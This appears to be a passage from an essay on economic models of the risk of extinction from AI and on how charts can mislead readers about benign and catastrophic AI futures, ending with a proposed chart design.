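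Caring more about the future makes a planner more cautious in some cases but not others. It does when AI brings only faster growth and θ is above 1, because ordinary growth will eventually approach the ceiling and a patient planner can wait. In the recalculated case with θ at 1.5, lowering the discount rate from 3% to 0.2% reduces the acceptable risk from 16% to 4%. Growiec and Prettner write that a more patient population would accept a higher immediate risk, but in their table this holds consistently only when θ is 1 or lower, and at 1.5 the most patient planner accepts the least risk.

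A planner would accept much more risk if AI also lengthened lives. Jones lowers the discount rate until the value of later years shrinks by 0.55% a year without AI. Halving the death rate then reduces this to 0.05%. With θ at 2, the planner would accept a 91% risk of extinction for a singularity with longer lives, but only 3.1% for one without them. The 91% figure is very sensitive to the discount rate, because the value of the future is roughly proportional to one divided by that rate, so small changes to a rate near zero have a large effect. In a simpler example, where a fixed number of people are born each year and live twice as long, the maximum acceptable risk is 50%.

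It is also doubtful that preferences about individual deaths apply to the whole species. In Jones's model, a certainty that 10% of people die is as bad as a 10% chance that everyone does, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. He acknowledges that many people consider the second much worse, which would justify lower limits on risk. Growiec and Prettner add an evolutionary reason. If people die independently, the survivors can have children and the population recovers, but after an extinction nobody is left to have children. They cite Robson and Samuelson, who found that evolution should favour more caution about shared risks than about equally large individual ones.

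They propose raising the discount rate if society gives extinction extra weight, but this barely changes the acceptable risk. In their table, raising ρ from 3% to 5% leaves that risk at 0.28% when θ is 1.5 and slightly increases it when θ is 2, because a higher discount rate also reduces the value of the future that extinction would destroy. Counting extinction as a greater loss would work better. If the planner treated it as twice as bad as the welfare lost, the recalculated limit would fall from 16% to 8%. Neither Jones nor Growiec and Prettner offer a way to measure how large the extra weight should be.

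## How to read a chart that mixes benign and catastrophic futures

A chart of AI futures usually shows a few lines, an axis and a short caption. The shape of the lines depends on choices about measures, dates and probabilities, which captions often omit. A reader can recover most of these choices by asking six questions.

| Question | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| What does the axis count? | Comparing a ten-year total with a yearly rate, or taking output for living standards |
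| Did a model produce the line? | Looking for evidence in a curve that someone drew by hand |
| Is it a single history or an average? | Taking uncertainty about a date for a slow decline |
| Does it have a probability? | Giving every line the same chance |
| Which dates does it assume? | Treating a chosen starting year as a prediction |
| Which futures are missing? | Taking the lowest line for the worst case |

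### The measure and the scale

The axis may show total output, output per living person or human consumption, and extinction affects each of these differently. Readers can also confuse a total gain with a yearly rate. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), a commentary on rival forecasts, mentions a 25-fold difference between Acemoglu's projection and Korinek's, which seems to come from dividing 18% by 0.71%. But Korinek's 18% is growth per year, while Acemoglu's 0.71% is a gain over ten years, or about 0.07% a year, so the yearly rates differ by a factor of about 250.

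The scale of the axis matters as much as the measure. On a linear axis, equal distances stand for equal amounts. Suppose a chart is 10 centimetres tall, with 2024 set to 100, and its benign singularity line reaches the top at 5,000 in 2050. The trend line ends at 163, about 3 millimetres above the bottom, and the line with a modest AI boost ends at 168, a tenth of a millimetre higher. Extinction, at zero, is about 3 millimetres below the trend line, so it looks only slightly worse than ordinary growth.

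On a logarithmic axis, equal distances stand for equal ratios, so steady growth is a straight line and faster growth is a steeper one. If the axis runs from 10 to 10,000, the trend ends 4 centimetres up and the benign singularity 9 centimetres up, so both are easy to see. But a logarithmic axis has no zero, because each step down only divides the value by ten, from 100 to 10 to 1 to 0.1 and so on.

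The designer therefore has to let the extinction line run off the bottom or stop it at the lowest label. A line that drops from 163 and stops at 10 looks like a 94% loss of output, which would leave survivors. Epidemic charts have the same problem. *Is my visualization better than yours?*, an experiment with charts of daily Covid-19 cases, started the labels at 0 on the linear axis and at 1 on the logarithmic axis. This does less harm than it would on a chart of output, because one case is the smallest number above zero and output has no such minimum.

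### Lines from models and lines drawn by hand

Readers can test a line from a model by changing its assumptions, which they can't do with a hand-drawn curve. The Anthropic scenarios mentioned at the start come from *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026). Korinek, Jones and colleagues also published an online tool that lets anyone set how many tasks AI affects, how widely companies use it and how much it raises productivity, and see the resulting path of GDP.

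Drawing a line by hand instead of calculating it matters less for extinction than for a benign singularity. Human consumption after extinction is zero in every model, so only the date of the drop and the path before it need to be calculated, whereas a benign singularity line needs a calculation for its height at every point.

A model's results also depend on assumptions that may be false. The RAND simulations discussed earlier come from *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025). Sytsma calls the assistive world "Tool World" and the autonomous one "Agent World", and sorts his assumptions into five classes, from well established to pure speculation. The assumption that most affects the results, the number of AI workers that a given amount of computing power can run, is in the second-weakest class, and its highest value is a thousand times its lowest.

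Charts that combine other people's forecasts are harder to check. AI Frontiers plots nine forecasts on one chart of US GDP from 2026 to 2035, although one source models the whole world's output and another covers 47 countries. The article puts the gap between the forecasts in 2035 at nearly a quadrillion dollars, and AI's largest contribution to growth at 30% a year. Even with another 2% of ordinary growth, US GDP would rise from about $31 trillion to about $500 trillion in ten years, which is half the stated gap. Reaching a quadrillion would take average growth of more than 40% a year. One forecast may accelerate over the decade, but readers can't tell from the chart.

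### Sudden drops that look like slopes

As shown earlier, the average of many histories with sudden extinctions slopes downward. A chart of a single history can show the same slope if it joins the data points with straight lines.

Suppose output per person grows at 1.9% a year from 100 in 2024, and everyone dies in the middle of 2034. A chart with one point every five years shows 112 for 2030 and 0 for 2035. The line between them passes through 45 in 2033, when output per person would be 118, so the sudden extinction looks like a five-year depression.

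Plotting GDP yearly shortens the slope but doesn't remove it, because each point covers a whole year's production. In 2034 people would produce for only six months, so GDP would be about 60. The points for 2033, 2034 and 2035 would be 118, 60 and 0, so the line would fall for two years. Software that fits a smooth curve through the points can add a false rise before the drop, or a dip below zero after it.

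A slope that lasts only one or two intervals between data points may come entirely from the lines connecting the points. A longer slope reflects either an economic process or an average over uncertain catastrophe dates.

### Equal lines and unequal chances

When a chart draws four futures as lines of the same thickness, readers can't tell which is likelier. A reader who treats them as equally likely gives extinction a 25% chance, even if the chart's designer thinks it is 5%. The reader's estimate also depends on how many versions of ordinary growth the chart includes. With six ordinary lines instead of two, the same reader would give extinction a 12.5% chance.

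Designers could make the lines for more likely futures thicker or less transparent. *Seeing Through the Forecast Clutter* (2026) examines such weighted lines for climate forecasts. They are less suitable for a chart that includes extinction, because if extinction is unlikely, the worst outcome becomes the hardest to see. If thickness is proportional to probability and the line for a 50% future is 2 millimetres thick, the line for a 5% chance of extinction is only 0.2 millimetres thick. It is safer to print each future's probability next to its line.

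A probability attached to a line on the chart must apply to a group of futures, since the chance that output in 2050 will be exactly 163 is practically zero. A 50% label on the trend line can only mean that futures roughly like it have a combined probability of 50%. The groups must also cover every possibility without overlapping, or their probabilities won't add up to 100%.

### Why neither the mean nor the median describes the risk

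Suppose the trend, at 163 in 2050, has a probability of 50%, and the boosted line, at 168, has 40%. The benign singularity, at 5,000, and extinction, at zero, have 5% each. The median, which has half the probability on either side, is 163. The mean is

0.50 × 163 + 0.40 × 168 + 0.05 × 5,000 + 0.05 × 0 ≈ 399

No future on the chart has output close to the mean of 399, and there is a 95% chance that output will be less than half the mean. The benign singularity accounts for five eighths of the mean. The table changes one part of the example at a time.

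| Version of the example | Chance of extinction | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 5% | 163 | 399 |
| Benign singularity reaches 50,000 | 5% | 163 | 2,649 |
| Five points move from trend to extinction | 10% | 163 | 391 |
| Forty points move from trend to extinction | 45% | 163 | 334 |
| Extinction left out, other weights scaled up | 0% | 163 | 420 |

The median is the same in every row, even when the chance of extinction rises from 5% to 45%. The mean depends far more on the height of the benign line than on the chance of extinction. Doubling that chance lowers the mean by 8 points, and raising the benign line from 5,000 to 5,163 would bring the mean back to 399. Nobody knows the height of the benign line to within 3%. A value of 5,000 requires growth of 16% a year from 2024 to 2050, while 50,000 requires 27%, and the models discussed earlier allow for both.

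A range can also mislead. A 90% range usually leaves out the lowest and highest 5% of outcomes, which in this example are exactly the two extreme futures. It would run from 163 to 168, making the outcome look nearly certain, while a 95% range would run from 0 to 5,000. Averaging on a logarithmic scale fails too, because it gives the geometric mean, which multiplies the outcomes together and is therefore zero if extinction has any probability, however small.

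The mean also misleads in Sytsma's simulations because a few very fast runs pull it up. Across 1,000 runs, output in Agent World averages about 3.6 times that in Tool World by 2045, but the median gap in growth would make it only about 1.7 times as large. A single run with a thousandfold gap in output would add 1 to the average.

Readers need the risk as a separate number, which in the example is a 5% chance of extinction by 2050. If both extreme futures begin with a singularity, in which machines overtake people, that event has a 10% probability and kills everyone half the time. A chart with four separate lines makes extinction look like a remote alternative to a boom, but under these weights a singularity is equally likely to lead to either.

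### Start dates and end dates

The height of a benign line depends heavily on when the boom begins. If growth jumps from 1.9% to 20% in 2027, output reaches about 7,000 by 2050, compared with about 1,900 if the jump comes in 2035. Both lines describe the same technology, and a chart with only one of them doesn't show how much the starting year matters. Sytsma handles this better by choosing the year in which AI workers can start to multiply at random from 2026 to 2030. An extinction line is at zero in 2050 whatever the date, but the date determines how long people have to prevent the extinction.

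The last year on the axis also affects how readers interpret a chart. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030, largely because their model covers only AI's effects on cognitive work and leaves out rapid progress in robotics. In their extreme scenario, GDP in 2030 is about 149 (2024 = 100) and growing at 15.4% a year. If that rate continued until 2050, which they don't claim, GDP would reach about 3,200, close to the benign singularity in the example. A reader who sees only the part up to 2030 could mistake the extreme scenario for a strong boom that ends there.

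### What three scenario sets leave out

Korinek and colleagues don't assign probabilities to their three scenarios. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) don't either, and call the task "exceedingly difficult". Their paper, *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, studies four futures for the US federal budget over the next 30 years. In the mildest, productivity grows half a percentage point a year faster than the Congressional Budget Office projects, everyone gains in proportion, and federal debt rises to 136% of GDP instead of 175%. In the most disruptive, productivity grows one percentage point a year faster, the number of workers falls by 6%, and all the extra income goes to rich owners of capital.

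The table compares these two sets with Sytsma's two worlds, which date from October 2025.

| Scenario set | Period | Range of paths | Treatment of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korinek and colleagues | 2024 to 2030 | GDP of 114.5, 122.1 or 149.3 in 2030 (2024 = 100), against 112.7 without AI | Named among the omissions |
| Sytsma | 2025 to 2045 | Average growth of 2.0% (tools) or 5.8% (agents), against 1.8% without AI | Assumes that people solve the safety problem |
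| Dynan and colleagues | 30 years | Productivity growth 0.5 or 1 point above the official projection | Absent from the alternatives they list as omitted |

AI makes the economy larger in all nine scenarios, at least on average in Sytsma's case. The omitted alternatives that Dynan and colleagues list are mild ones, in which AI has little effect, narrows inequality or lets people work less.

Such studies can reasonably leave out extinction, because a budget office has nothing to plan for if everyone is dead, and a model of job losses can't be used to estimate how likely an AI takeover is. But these reasons don't apply to catastrophes with survivors. A financial collapse or an attack on power grids would cut tax revenue just when governments needed to spend more, so a study of public debt should include a catastrophe of this kind.

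Leaving out catastrophe also changes how readers understand the remaining labels. When the fastest of three booms is labeled "extreme," the scenarios seem to cover the full range of what could happen. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* repeats the warning that the Anthropic scenarios exclude catastrophic risks, but only near the end. Someone who stopped reading after the numbers would conclude that the worst case is 12% unemployment in an economy a third larger than it would otherwise be. Korinek and colleagues write that the omitted forces, including catastrophic risks, could be important in any of their scenarios. This is a better way to think about catastrophe than as a separate line on the chart, because it attaches a risk to each level of growth.

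Sytsma also gives readers a way to judge how much the omission matters. He calculates that the safety of Tool World would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times a year's GDP, depending on risk aversion, to make up for its slower growth until 2045. For the United States, that is roughly $36 to $85 trillion. At the official value of about $10 million a life, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion, so an immediate extinction risk of 1 to 2.5% would cancel the gain from faster growth. If faster growth continued after 2045, Sytsma's highest estimate would be 7.7 times a year's GDP, and the break-even risk about 7%. A future that is missing from the chart could therefore reverse the ranking of the two worlds even if it is fairly unlikely.

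A different problem with the Dallas Fed chart is that it includes catastrophe without a probability. Wynne and Derr put little weight on extinction but give no number, and a Moneywise headline lists extinction with infinite wealth and slightly faster productivity growth as three possible futures. Thornhill goes further and treats the extinction line as a modelling result. "Little weight" could mean 1% or 5%. In Jones's model of safety spending, with the units corrected as described earlier, a 1% risk justifies spending nothing, while a 5% risk justifies spending about 8% of GDP.

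Leaving catastrophe out of a chart is easier to fix than leaving out a probability. A sentence on the chart can warn readers that catastrophe is missing, but it cannot supply a missing probability.

### Whether scenarios need probabilities

Climate scientists have argued for a quarter of a century about whether to assign probabilities to scenarios. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate research, published 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100 and declined to say which were more likely. The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in the journal Nature the following year. He argued that policymakers need probabilities to judge how serious a danger is, and that if experts don't provide them, people with less knowledge will make up their own. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied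 that emissions depend on choices people have yet to make, and that probabilities for such choices lack the scientific basis that probabilities have in the natural sciences.

Later experience supports Schneider's prediction about how people use scenarios without probabilities. Researchers and journalists often presented the highest of a newer set of emission pathways as "business as usual". Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters criticized this in Nature in 2020 because that pathway had become increasingly unlikely.

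The same disagreement has arisen over AI. Peter McCrory, one of the economists behind the Anthropic scenarios, told Axios that the scenarios aren't predetermined and that people have some power over which of them comes true. This is a sound objection to a single probability of extinction, which would mix the danger of the technology with a guess about how people will respond to it. But it doesn't apply to conditional probabilities, such as the chance of extinction if companies develop AI at full speed and the chance if they slow down. Decision-makers need these because they can influence the speed of development.

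In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) show that researchers can collect such numbers. Besides economic forecasts, their survey asked for the probability of slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI by 2030. So that the three scenarios covered every outcome, they told respondents to choose whichever fitted best on balance. According to Futurism's *Cloudy Forecast*, the respondents included 69 economists, 52 AI specialists and 38 forecasters with excellent track records. The average economist gave moderate progress 47% and rapid progress 14%, which leaves 39% for slow progress. If progress is rapid, economists expect GDP growth of only 3.5% a year by 2050.

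These are opinions, and there is no record of past cases to test them against. But they are explicit, so others can dispute them. A similar survey could ask for the chance of extinction under each scenario.

A spread of opinions, however, shows how much people disagree, not how likely each outcome is. Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults and fed their model the answers of the 3,259 who completed every relevant question. The middle half of these answers imply that AI will make GDP between 3% and 19% larger by 2030. This doesn't mean the true figure has a 50% chance of falling in that range, because people can share the same mistake.

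### How people read forecast charts

Most research on reading such charts concerns epidemics and weather, where the worst outcomes are familiar. *Mapping the Landscape of COVID-19 Crisis Visualizations* (2021) examined 57 forecasting charts from the pandemic and found that 48 marked uncertainty. Of those, 29 used a range around the forecast, and 14 compared models or scenarios. Only five charts showed several hypothetical outcomes, the type closest to a chart of AI futures.

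Lace Padilla and colleagues ran three studies, with 1,299 participants in total, on line charts of Covid-19 deaths. Trust rose as they added forecast lines, then levelled off at between six and nine. People trusted simpler charts most, including those with a single forecast or a 95% range. They also kept a high level of trust in ranges labelled 50% or 25%, although a correct 25% range misses the outcome three times out of four. People shown the 95% range were the most likely to make predictions that didn't match the real trend. This is a concern for charts of AI futures, because readers may trust a clean line or band regardless of how it was produced.

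Written warnings may help if they are on the chart. *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (2026) reports three preregistered studies with 923 participants, who made decisions using line charts with a range around the forecast. Some charts also used text, icons, colour, transparency or blurred edges to show how confident experts were in the forecast. The first study confirmed that this information can change people's decisions. Wynne and Derr's doubts about their extreme lines might therefore have influenced readers more if they had appeared on the chart instead of in the paragraph below it, although the studies didn't test charts with several scenarios.

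The evidence on logarithmic axes is mixed. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* found that they help people foresee where exponential growth is heading, at least at rates of around 31%, because people only have to extend a straight line. Changing the range of the axis didn't affect their predictions. Two experiments with Covid-19 graphs reached different conclusions about whether the scale affects attitudes. *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences* found the effects its title names, while *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support* found no effect on support for confinement. The two results may be compatible, since people can misread an axis and still favour the same policy. Both experiments concern a quantity that rises, so they don't show how people would read a line that falls to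 zero, which a logarithmic axis can't display.

### A better chart

The chart should have two panels with the same years on the horizontal axis. The upper panel plots human consumption divided by the number of people alive at the start, on a logarithmic axis with small tick marks between the labels. In futures that end in extinction, the line stops at a cross on the stated date, labelled "extinction, zero from here", instead of sloping towards the bottom. If the date is uncertain, several thin lines can stop at different dates. The lower panel plots the chance that humanity is still alive, on a linear axis from 0 to 100%, so a gradual decline there can only mean accumulating risk.

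Each line needs a short label with its probability, who estimated it and when. If estimates differ, the label should give the range. A note under the chart should give the equation behind each line, or identify the line as hand-drawn, and give the year it leaves the trend. The note should also list important futures that the chart omits, such as a disappointing technology, a collapse with a partial recovery, or a boom in which people lose control of the economy. The chart should not show an overall mean.

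Extinction shouldn't be a separate future alongside the others. It belongs to each group of futures as a risk, so the earlier example would look like this:

| Group of futures | Probability | Chance of extinction by 2050 within the group | Level in 2050 if people survive (2024 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend growth | 50% | 0% | 163 |
| Modest AI boost | 40% | 0% | 168 |
| Singularity | 10% | 50% | 5,000 |
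| All futures | 100% | 5% | 163 (median) |

This layout shows two claims that the original four lines hid. The first is that the odds after a singularity are 50-50. The second, represented by the two zeros, is that extinction cannot happen while AI remains an ordinary technology. Someone who worries that terrorists could use such AI to design a virus would want to replace the zeros with a small positive number.

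Nobody has tested this design, and two panels may confuse some readers. Before publishing such a chart, its author could show it to a few dozen people and ask how likely extinction is by 2050. If many answer 25% or 50%, the labels need more work.
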